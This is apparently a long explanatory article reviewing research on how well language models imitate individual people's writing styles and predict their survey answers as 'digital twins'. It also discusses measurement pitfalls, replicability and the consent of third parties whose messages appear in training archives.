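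A third method counts features that a reader could name, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "but". It then calculates how far a text lies from the author's usual values. If x is the list of the text's features, μ the author's averages, and Σ a table of how those features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If Margaret's texts average 14 words a sentence with a standard deviation of 2, an imitation that averages 20 is three standard deviations away. The same six-word difference would matter less for someone whose sentence length varies more.

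The fourth method is a detector of machine text such as GPTZero, which can't tell Margaret's emails from her neighbour's.

### What five samples achieve

Wang and colleagues used all four methods in *Catch Me If You Can?*, their 2025 study of emails, blogs, news articles and Reddit posts by 400 people. GPT-4.1 summarised each of about 40,000 test texts. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, then used the summary and five other texts by the same author to write a new version in that author's style. The verifier compared this version with the original. As a control, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

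With five samples, the verifier accepted about 96% of the imitated emails but only 17% to 21% of the imitated blog posts. The table gives averages for the four models also tested in the control. An attribution counts as correct if the target is in the top five.

| Genre | Verified, five samples (%) | Verified, no samples (%) | Attributed, five samples (%) | Attributed, no samples (%) | Attributed, real texts (%) |
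|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 95 |
| Emails | 96 | 85 | 60 | 28 | 80 |
| Reddit posts | 61 | 53 | 30 | 19 | 90 |
| Blog posts | 19 | 9 | 40 | 18 | 96 |

Using ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the test text made the imitations worse, lowering attribution for emails from 69% to 36% in a follow-up with fewer authors. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of the author's range.

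### How an article passes without any samples

In the control condition, the models had no sample of a journalist's writing, yet the verifier accepted 93% to 94% of their news articles as that journalist's work. The models could have learned the journalist's style from their training data, but the more likely explanation is that the articles covered the same topic. Each model wrote from a summary of the article that the verifier then compared with its version, so the two shared names, events and probably many words.

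The verifier's record on real articles shows how strong this effect is. It was right about 89% of the time on a set in which 60% of the pairs had different authors. Even if every mistake was a false match, it wrongly matched at most 18% of those pairs (an error rate of 0.108 divided by 0.6). The model and the journalist always reported the same events, which two journalists in a random pair seldom do.

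The improvement from adding writing samples is a fairer measure of what the models learned about style. Verification scores rose by 3 points for news, 11 for emails, 8 for Reddit and 10 for blogs. The samples therefore helped about as much with blogs as with emails, and most of the gap between emails (96%) and blogs (19%) existed without them. This comparison is crude, because emails had only 15 points left to gain. Attribution scores, which had more room to rise, increased by 31 points for emails and 22 for blogs.

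The low blog score is harder to explain away. By the same arithmetic, the verifier must have accepted at least 78% of real pairs of posts by the same blogger, but it accepted 19% of the imitations. Yet on the distance measure, 83% of the imitated posts in the follow-up were closer to the target's usual patterns than to other bloggers', about the same as for real posts in the main study. The imitations seem to match the habits that are easy to count but lack something else the verifier had learned to detect.

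### Giving every imitation the same content

Zeng and Nini removed the advantage of a shared topic. For emails, text messages and tweets, they chose one text by an uninvolved writer and had GPT-4o rewrite it in each target's style. For some of their six verifiers, they also replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels. "I walked slowly to the old station" would become something like "I VERB ADVERB to the ADJECTIVE NOUN", leaving mostly sentence structure to compare.

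They reported the results as log-likelihood ratios, the usual form for forensic evidence:

LLR = log [P(evidence | same author) / P(evidence | different authors)]

A positive score is evidence that the same person wrote both texts. The large majority of scores were negative, whether GPT-4o received a one-sentence instruction or followed an elaborate procedure of planning and voting. Emails came closest to passing, and tweets were the easiest to reject. Zeng and Nini trust their own result more than Wang and colleagues' high email scores because theirs came from established forensic verifiers. The difference in content seems to explain the disagreement at least as well as the difference in verifiers.

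GPT-4o's imitations were detectable partly because they were less repetitive than the targets' own writing. They had a higher type–token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total. For example, someone may start half her emails with "Just a quick one", but a model producing polished prose will vary the opening. Two of the verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than real texts by the wrong person, so they may partly have been detecting machine writing.

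*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested how closely Qwen 3 could imitate 50 bloggers. LUAR, an authorship verifier trained on Reddit posts, compared the imitations with real posts. Real posts had an average similarity of 0.756 when they were by the same blogger and 0.626 when they were by different bloggers. The imitations' similarity to their targets was only 0.48 to 0.51, depending on the prompt, so they were less like the target's writing than another blogger's posts typically were.

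The model did adjust its style for each blogger, however. LUAR rated two imitations of the same blogger as more alike than two imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time. Shared subject matter may explain some of this, but the result still suggests that Qwen varied its style while always sounding mostly like Qwen.

### Why detectors and model judges disagree

GPTZero labelled over 99% of the real texts in Wang and colleagues' study as human. It labelled 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitated emails as human, but only 17% of GPT-4o's. The verifier, however, accepted 96% of both models' emails. On news, GPTZero labelled 31% of the imitations by Google's Gemma 3 as human and 0.1% of those by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero's developers tuned it to recognise GPT models. If so, the gap is due more to that tuning than to how well each company's model imitates people.

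Imitations can pass as human more often while matching the author's style less closely. When the researchers chose Reddit samples of about the same length as the test text, the share of imitations labelled human rose from 11% to 52%, but the share closest to the right author's usual patterns fell from 72% to 57%.

Model judges can also do worse than a simple comparison of style embeddings. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested GPT-4o against this method. Each was given a 500-word opening and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a model, and had to pick the author's. The embedding method chose the continuation more similar to the opening. When GPT-4o had written the other continuation, the embedding method was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o as judge was right 68% of the time. When Llama 70B had written it, the embedding method scored 81% and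 GPT-4o scored 85%, a difference too small to show which was better.

The results by genre were much more uneven. With GPT-4o's continuations, the judge identified the human author of fiction 96% of the time, against 70% for embeddings. On podcast transcripts, the embeddings were always right, while the judge was right only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. GPT-4o may have mistaken its own tidy version of speech for the real one. Abbas tested only whether each method could tell a person from a machine, which is easier than telling one person from another.

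A judge can also reward an imitation for matching the judge's own idea of the target. In PersonalBench, a model read each blogger's posts, listed five style traits, and then checked the imitations for them. Imitations written from a model-made style profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed only 43%. Sawant attributes this to circularity, because one model wrote the profile in much the same way as the other wrote the checklist. Repeated checklists for the same blogger also had little in common. Across 1,000 imitations, the correlation between the trait score and the LUAR score was only 0.013.

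The wording of the prompt can also distort the scores. When the prompt included the first sentence of the real post, the judge rated 50% of the outputs as text the blogger could have written, even though the model had no other information about the blogger. The figure was 22% when the prompt included a neutral summary instead.

### Choosing a person's words and writing them

TwinVoice, the benchmark by Du and colleagues, tests style together with content. It has a social part (microblogs), an interpersonal part (Telegram) and a narrative part with 1,187 lines of speech from characters in eight novels. The average accuracy over the three parts at picking the real reply from four options was 76% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% for GPT-5-Chat.

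Claude's average combines 90% on the novels with 54% on the microblogs. Some of that gap may come from the wrong options, not from fictional characters being easier. Models wrote the wrong options for the novels, which may have made the real line easier to pick out, while the wrong options for the microblogs were real replies by other users. The microblog score is the better guide to how well models recognize an ordinary person's writing.

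When the models wrote the replies, the judge, GPT-5, preferred GPT-5-Chat's reply to the three wrong options 48.5% of the time and Claude's reply 47.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best model's replies averaged only 2.13 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones.

Du and colleagues divide style and content into six capabilities. Models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memories. The paper's abstract lists syntax, not tone, as a weak point, so the exact order is uncertain.

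Three human annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions. They averaged 64%, and their majority vote was right 66% of the time, while GPT-5-Chat scored 60%. The paper describes this as clear headroom, but the gap between 66% and 60% is only three questions. The 66% is also not an upper limit, because a friend of the user might do far better than annotators who had only the same fifteen posts as the model.

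### Do newer models and fine-tuning change the picture?

Results from 2026 don't overturn the finding that prompted models struggle to copy ordinary people's writing styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, the model read three reviews (about 2,100 words) and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples, defined as 1 minus their similarity under the writing-style model LUAR, was below 0.265. That threshold best separated pairs of real reviews by the same person from pairs by two different people.

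Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%, and the other four models, including GPT 5.2 Pro, passed between 0% and 1.5%. Except for Gemini's, the imitations were on average further from the target than a different reviewer's text would be, which agrees with PersonalBench's results.

Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. It reproduced 743 sentences exactly with the simpler prompt and 690 with the prompt that forbade copying. It also reused nearly all of a sentence in which one reviewer complained about buying "the Proctor-Silex", replacing the brand with "the off-brand torture device". Some repetition is part of a person's style, but the reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences between the two halves of their reviews. Most of the other models reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did.

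The test probably overstates how well the models imitate ordinary people, because Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style out of 2,144. Even within that group, five of the six models imitated the more consistent writers better. Reviewers with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate. Someone whose style varies from day to day may therefore be harder to copy than someone whose style is unusual but consistent.

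Fine-tuning improves imitation more than prompting does, although much of the evidence comes from literary authors. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of imitating 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. Six attribution programs attributed about 24% of GPT-4's prompted imitations to the target author, and 53% of those from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. But the fine-tuned model also reused far more of the author's text, with an overlap score of 40 out of 100, compared with 4 for GPT-4.

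To reduce the copying, the researchers first trained an add-on on plain restatements of the author's passages, which keep the content but lose most of the style. They took the directions V that this add-on relied on most, and removed them from the model's internal activations x while it learned the style:

x′ = (I − VVᵀ)x

Recognition rose slightly to 56.5%, and overlap fell to 27. When the researchers also specified the passage's content, GPT-4 followed it almost perfectly, but the programs recognised the style only 11% of the time. The new method scored 55% on style and 68% on content. Four of the six attribution programs used the same technique as the new method, although all six ranked the methods in the same order.

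Unlike Margaret, these authors left whole books. Still, fine-tuning helped with private messages in the studies with acquaintances, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage on short texts. When Qwen3-8B wrote titles for researchers' papers, its word overlap with the real titles was 0.46 after fine-tuning on each person's earlier titles and 0.37 with five examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence about style, because a title is mostly content.

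*Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a training method that suggests how to separate an ordinary person's style from the content of their writing. Other models paraphrase each of a user's paragraphs, and a small model learns to turn the paraphrase back into the original. Because both versions have the same content, the small model mainly learns how the person writes. A fair test would give the trained model new content from someone else, as Zeng and Nini did, and count any sentences it copied from the user's old texts.

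## Can a model predict an ordinary person's answers and choices?

Programs that compare writing styles take no account of whether a model has its target's opinions right. Researchers who build digital twins mostly do the opposite, ignoring the wording and checking the answers. A digital twin is a model set up with one real person's data to answer new questions as that person would. A typical test has four steps:

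1. A person gives a long interview or fills in a long questionnaire.
2. The researchers hold back some of the answers and put the rest into the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer as that person.
3. The model answers the held-back questions, or new ones that the person answers separately.
4. A program compares the model's answers with the person's.

Researchers can check a model's predictions about an ordinary person against that person's own answers, without having to judge how closely the model resembles her. If Margaret Ellis says that she would pay more tax for better hospitals and the model imitating her predicts that she wouldn't, the model is wrong, however much it sounds like her. Predictions of a fictional character's decisions can be checked in the same way, against what the novelist wrote.

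A model can often predict a person's answers without any information about them, because many questions have an answer that most people give. An accuracy figure therefore means little without baselines to compare it with. The usual baselines are random answers, the most common answer, and the answers of a model given only the person's demographics, such as age, sex, education and political party.

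### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind, with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and their views on society, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), a personality questionnaire, five games played for real money, and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

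The researchers used GPT-4o in an earlier analysis and have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. The table shows how often each method picked the exact option the participant had chosen.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
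| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7 |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4 |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5 |

Using demographics was only about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while using the interview was ten points more accurate. The twins therefore captured something about individuals beyond their age, race and party. A small part of the interview was enough to get most of the benefit, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

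Sometimes the twin only had to find the answer in the interview. In a check on 200 participants, the interview stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after the screening for overlap, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inference is part of knowing someone, but it is closer to careful reading than to sharing the person's way of thinking.

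### How often do people agree with themselves?

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to be right every time. Retest consistency is how often a person repeats an answer when someone asks the same question later, and researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by it:

normalised accuracy = accuracy / retest consistency

The other main dataset for digital twins shows how this works. Toubia (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, describes a survey of 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering about 500 questions in four waves. The questions cover demographics, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences, along with classic experiments on biased judgement. The last wave repeated some earlier tasks, which gives a measure of retest consistency. The twins' average accuracy on held-back tasks was 71.7%, and participants repeated about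 82% of their own answers:

0.717 / 0.817 ≈ 0.88

The result is often reported as 88%, which sounds as if the twin were nearly as good as the person. But a method with no personal information can also get a high normalised score. In Park and colleagues' study, giving everyone the most common answer yields 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%. The twin with both interview and survey answers gets 92%, so the informative part of the scale is much shorter than it looks. A better measure is how far a twin gets from the most common answer to the person's own consistency:

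(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

By this measure, the best twin covers about two-thirds of the distance, the interview alone covers half, and demographics cover about a twentieth.

A twin's accuracy can also exceed the person's retest consistency. Suppose Margaret gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), but a twin that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be about 110% (0.90 / 0.82). A twin with a normalised score of 88% could therefore have room to improve by more than 12 percentage points.

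### How much of the score is personal?

Toubia's first results didn't include a twin given only demographics, so they couldn't show how much the 500 answers had helped. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

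A near miss earned partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. High scores are easy to get, because a twin that always answered 4 would never be off by more than half the scale and would score at least 0.5 on every question.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
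|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (model with an empty profile) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| About 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twin beat random answers by 0.119 (0.748 − 0.629), and that lead has three parts:

- The model with an empty profile accounts for 0.105, or 88% of the lead.
- Demographics add 0.012, or 10%.
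- The remaining personal answers add 0.002, or about 2%.

The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.37). On a seven-point scale, all the information about a person, including demographics, reduced the model's average error from about 1.6 points to 1.5. Nearly all the model's accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer.

The twins do better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. A model therefore scores higher if it can tell people apart. The full profile clearly improved on demographics, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. But 0.197 is still low, accounting for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

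Twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. Suppose Margaret rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates his at 4. Twins built only from their demographics might answer 3 for both, which is wrong by one point each time. Twins built from more information might answer 3 and 5, which is still wrong by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order. The second pair is better for finding out which neighbour feels more helpless, but no better for predicting either one's answer.

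Correlations in other studies can look much higher because they measure something else. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated theirs across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can get a high correlation of that kind just by knowing what is typical. This probably explains why, in the current version of Park and colleagues' paper, twins given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits, even though their average error of 0.65 points was the same as for giving everyone the sample average. Using the interview and survey answers together did improve predictions, raising the correlation to 0.86 and reducing the error to 0.47.

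### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five patterns in the twins' mistakes. The most basic is that twins don't differ enough from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A full twin's answers were also closer to those of the model with an empty profile than to those of the person it was meant to imitate. The average distances were 0.175 and 0.252, on a scale where 1 is the full range. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because people's answers include slips and changes of mood that no model could predict.

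Twins also give stereotyped answers. The full twin's answers were even closer to those of the twin given only demographics, at an average distance of 0.132. If Margaret is a retired churchgoer who loves video games, her twin may answer like a typical retired churchgoer even though her love of games is in its prompt.

The third distortion is that accuracy differed between groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This may be partly because some groups answer less consistently than others. Park and colleagues also found gaps by education and income, but when the prompt included interview and survey answers, these were no larger than the gaps in how consistently participants repeated their own answers.

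The twins' opinions also erred in particular directions, so polling more twins won't cancel out the errors. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They also rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had come up with them.

Finally, twins were too rational and knew too much. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, give an example from the Twin-2K-500 experiments. People's estimates of how many countries there are in Africa tend to drift towards an arbitrary number they have just seen, but twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another task, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but twins running on the five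 models with published rates refused it less than 10% of the time.

A twin may show a human bias only because its training data described that bias. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly favoured the default option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. A researcher who tested the twins only on famous experiments would conclude that they shared people's biases.

Better data and newer models reduce some of these problems. When Park and colleagues gave their twins interview and survey answers rather than only demographics, the twins' agreement with the actual person rose from 61% to 73%, and their agreement with a generic simulation fell from 75% to 64%. The spread of the twins' answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the participants' own. Their excess rationality did not decrease. In Zhang and Ma's tests, though, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases and similar effects,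 while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

### When personal data help

Surprisingly, a two-hour interview added ten points in one study, while 500 answers added almost nothing in the other. A better model is probably not the main reason. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other systems, and their highest correlation was 0.232, with GPT-4.1 at a different setting. But these models are all older than Claude Opus 5.5, so the model may explain part of the difference.

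A more likely reason is how closely the personal data relate to the questions. Many items in the General Social Survey concern politics, religion, work and family, which people discuss when they tell their life story. A personality test is much less informative about whether someone will share a particular article. Peng and colleagues checked how much information the 500 answers contained by training XGBoost, a standard prediction program, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, without having seen anyone's answers to the question. The model evidently made reasonable use of data that contained little relevant information.

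Results from German households fit this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave small open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. They then tested the models on 183 other questions from it, again with partial credit for near misses. With the answers laid out as a dialogue, the model Qwen 3 scored about 65% with an empty profile, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with the full profile. The best accuracy for any model was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies.

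Here the personal answers beyond demographics added more than five points. But the survey asks mainly about circumstances, such as jobs, housing, migration and income, and only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. If someone has said that she rents her flat and doesn't work, her answers to questions about mortgages and overtime are easier to predict. The result shows that models can infer a person's other circumstances from a detailed record of her life, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict what she thinks.

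Personal data can also help a model predict someone's judgements if the data includes earlier judgements of the same kind. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Each digital twin, a model given one smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, predicted the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating out of five 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. On average, twins were 12 percentage points more accurate than models without the earlier ratings.

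The gain may have little to do with the messages. Some people rate everything "very good", and seven ratings are enough to detect that habit. None of the methods the twins were compared with could use a person's earlier ratings, so it would have been useful to include a simple rule that repeats each smoker's most frequent rating. If that rule did as well as the twins, the twins would have learned how generously each smoker rates messages, but not which messages work for that smoker.

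Zhang and Ma tested relevance more directly by having twins fill in a personality questionnaire from different selections of a person's other answers. The answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full set and occasionally better, while demographics alone did much worse. Margaret's twin may therefore predict what she will plant better from her answers to ten well-chosen questions about gardening than from her answers to 500 general ones.

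A person's ordinary writing seems to be a poor substitute for their answers to relevant questions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's estimates of their openness to new experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, while two much smaller models were off by an average of 0.47 without reading any posts.

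Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will usually be close. GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A low average error can therefore hide a failure to recognise unusual people, for whom a personal twin would be most useful. The models are old and the posts were few, so newer systems with more text might do better.

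### Choices with money at stake

Saying what one would do is different from doing it. In Park and colleagues' five games, participants made decisions that affected their pay, such as how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. The table shows the average error, with each choice placed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.39 |
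| Twin with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The sample's average choice | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographics only | 0.27 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 0.21 |

Even with two hours of interview and a long survey, the twins did no better than a rule that predicts the same average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how people act on them when money or reputation is involved. For example, someone may sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the money. Participants came closer to their own earlier decisions than any twin did, so their choices weren't entirely erratic.

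In experiments, digital twins can reproduce how a group reacts without predicting which people react. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. One tests framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced the effect well, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for people. The researchers then subtracted the average response to each version of the question to test whether the twins of unusually cautious people were also unusually cautious. The remaining differences between people had a correlation of 0.003 with those between their twins, and the median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

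This matters to anyone who hopes to replace some participants with twins. If ρ is that correlation, then even an unlimited supply of twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most

maximum reduction = ρ²

To reduce the number of participants by 10%, a researcher would need a correlation of at least √0.10, or about 0.32. The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26, which allows a reduction of less than 7%. Twins might still help a researcher choose which experiment to run, since that requires only a rough idea of how a group will react.

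Many of these tasks have no obvious connection with anything in a participant's profile, so Wang and colleagues also tried an easier case, in which knowing a person's party should help. It was a study of how much Democrats and Republicans think the other side dislikes and dehumanises them. GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.22, better than in nearly all of the other experiments but still too low to let researchers recruit many fewer participants. In each of three model families, the newer version matched the group results more closely, but in one family it was slightly worse at telling individuals apart.

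### Answering like someone without talking like them

In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, Park describes the model as trying to role-play the person it has interviewed. He and his colleagues tested only part of that role, because a survey supplies the question and the possible answers, whereas in a conversation Margaret decides whether to bring up parking charges, how annoyed to sound, and when to change the subject. Brunet therefore treats Park and colleagues' result as strong evidence about questionnaires, but not as evidence that a twin would convince people who know the person it imitates.

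A twin can predict a person's answers nearly as well without seeing a sentence in their own words. Park and colleagues had a model turn each interview into bullet points that kept the facts but removed the participant's way of speaking, and accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Fine-tuning on someone's messages, by contrast, seems to teach a model their style more than their opinions.

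Zhang and Ma compared the two abilities by having twins write instead of choosing from a list. The twins and the participants described memories of the pandemic in English and evaluated a scripted scene in Chinese. For all four models, a rich profile brought the content of the English texts closer to people's than demographics did, but it brought the grammatical patterns closer for only one model. In Chinese, a rich profile brought the grammar closer for all four models, but its effect on content depended on the model. In both languages, people mentioned more specific names, places and dates than the twins did, and their texts varied more in length. People also generally repeated themselves more.

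These comparisons were between groups of texts, so they don't show whether Margaret's sister would recognise any of them. A study that tested the same twins both with a survey and with people who know their targets would show how often a twin matches its target's opinions but not their way of talking.

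## Why are tests on ordinary people hard to repeat, and whose consent do they need?

Anyone can buy the novels behind a role-play benchmark and run the test again, so researchers in 2026 could test the newest models on LifeChoice questions from 2024. Repeating a test on Margaret Ellis would require her messages, which researchers can't publish without exposing her and everyone who has written to her. Publishing them would also spoil the test, because later models might have trained on them.

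### What is left after a study

Ng and colleagues published the code for ECHO but promised to delete all the data six months after publication, including the targets' answers and the machines' imitations of them. Deletion protects the ten targets, but it also prevents follow-up studies from reusing the data. For example, nobody can then add the missing control group of strangers to the original experiment.

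The same ethics statement says that no personal data went to third parties. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' use of Google Forms to collect the data and an OpenAI model to run every imitation. The researchers can delete their own copies, but what Google and OpenAI keep depends on those companies' terms.

*IMPersona* released code that others can run on their own messages, but not the messages of its 12 targets. Another team can test whether the method works again but can't check the original result. If that team got a pass rate of 60% instead of 44.4%, the cause could be different targets, different judges or a mistake in either study, and no outsider could compare the two sets of messages to find out.

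In *Who are you?*, a model imitated the lead author. The researchers destroyed the processed messages and the search index when the study closed, and Google has also retired the version of Gemini they used. The researchers write that nobody can run the system again, "including ourselves", and only the prompt template remains. The lead author presumably still has his original messages and could build something similar with a newer model, but the test would need new judges because the friends who judged the first one now know that one of the players was an AI. The researchers also never tested a version without the message archive, and they concede that a prompt alone might account for much of what they saw.

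### Twenty-four targets

The four studies in which acquaintances judged imitations had only 24 targets in total. Few people have years of messages available and are willing to share them, so researchers find it easiest to start with themselves. *Who are you?* gives this reason, calling it impractical to collect such data from other people. In *IMPersona*, each "experimenter" chose a sample of their own chats for the prompt, which suggests that its targets were also members of the research team or close to it.

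The 20 friends who judged the author's imitation came from the same circles. Seven were software engineers, seven were graduate students and three were startup founders. They ranged in age from 24 to 41.

Recruiting more judges can't make up for having too few targets. Let T be the number of targets and n the number of judgements. If σ_t measures how much the pass rate varies from one target to another, and σ_j how much judgements of the same target vary, the uncertainty in the average pass rate is roughly

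standard error = √(σ_t² / T + σ_j² / n)

Suppose pass rates vary between targets with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 12 targets, this variation alone gives a 95% margin of about eight points either way, however many friends take part. With one target, the margin is 29 points. The 15 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes the targets are a random sample of people, which they clearly aren't.

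People who text constantly are probably easier to imitate than people who don't. *Who are you?* notes that someone with a sparse record, or messages on only one platform, would be much harder to imitate than its author. Margaret phones her sister on Sundays and rarely texts, so these studies provide little evidence about how well a model could imitate her.

Another problem is that the same person was the target, built the system, designed the test and invited his own friends to judge it. He could affect the result without cheating, because he knew which of his habits the system copied and had to behave naturally while competing against it in the final round. The researchers acknowledge this risk of bias and suggest using a target from outside the team and independently recruited judges.

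### The other people in the archive

The author agreed to the use of his own messages, but his archive also involved 2,949 other people, who had written roughly 265,000 of the messages and had not explicitly consented. Even his own side of a conversation could reveal something about the other person. Tinder and Hinge let users download only the messages they sent, but a message such as "I hope the operation went well" still discloses that somebody had an operation.

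An ethics board reviewed the study. Only the author saw the raw messages, which stayed on his own device. He removed sensitive conversations, replaced names with codes and deleted the list linking the two. During the games, a facilitator could stop the chat if the model began to reveal anything about a third party, though this never happened.

Replacing names doesn't always hide who someone is, because a friend may still recognise a story about a bachelor party in New Orleans. It can also make the imitation worse, because the model can't mention the party to the right person if the data doesn't show which friend was there.

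*Who are you?* explains the objection using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and their agreement doesn't carry over to a different one. Someone who texts Margaret about a divorce has agreed to let Margaret know about it, but not to let a model search the message ten years later. European data protection law doesn't apply when people use their own correspondence for purely personal purposes, but *Who are you?* points out that this exemption doesn't amount to permission and is unlikely to cover a research project.

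*IMPersona* followed a stricter rule, using a conversation only if everyone in it had given explicit permission. The targets ran the processing scripts themselves, so nobody else saw their raw messages. They also controlled what the judges received from the models trained on their data.

The author could have applied that rule to most of an archive with 2,949 correspondents, because most of the messages were in a small share of the conversations. Three-quarters of the conversations had 20 messages or fewer, and half had five or fewer, so the longest quarter must have held more than 90% of all the messages. The author would have needed permission only from the people in those conversations, although that would still have meant asking a great many people.

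The missing conversations would probably come disproportionately from dating apps, however. These apps supplied more than a quarter of the author's conversations but only about 1% of his messages, and few of the matches would be likely to answer a request for consent. An imitation built without them would lack a side of him that his friends rarely see. That hardly matters if his friends are the judges, but it weakens any claim to have imitated the whole person.

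Some correspondents can't be asked at all. The author's archive included confidences from close friends who have since died.

### The dispute over Apple Messages

The same problem arose in a public product in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages on a Mac, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the person who installs the plugin has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations do not. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, objected that those other people would never be notified, and compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found that comparison "a little too strong", because the feature is off by default and needs the user's permission, but he still saw a significant risk.

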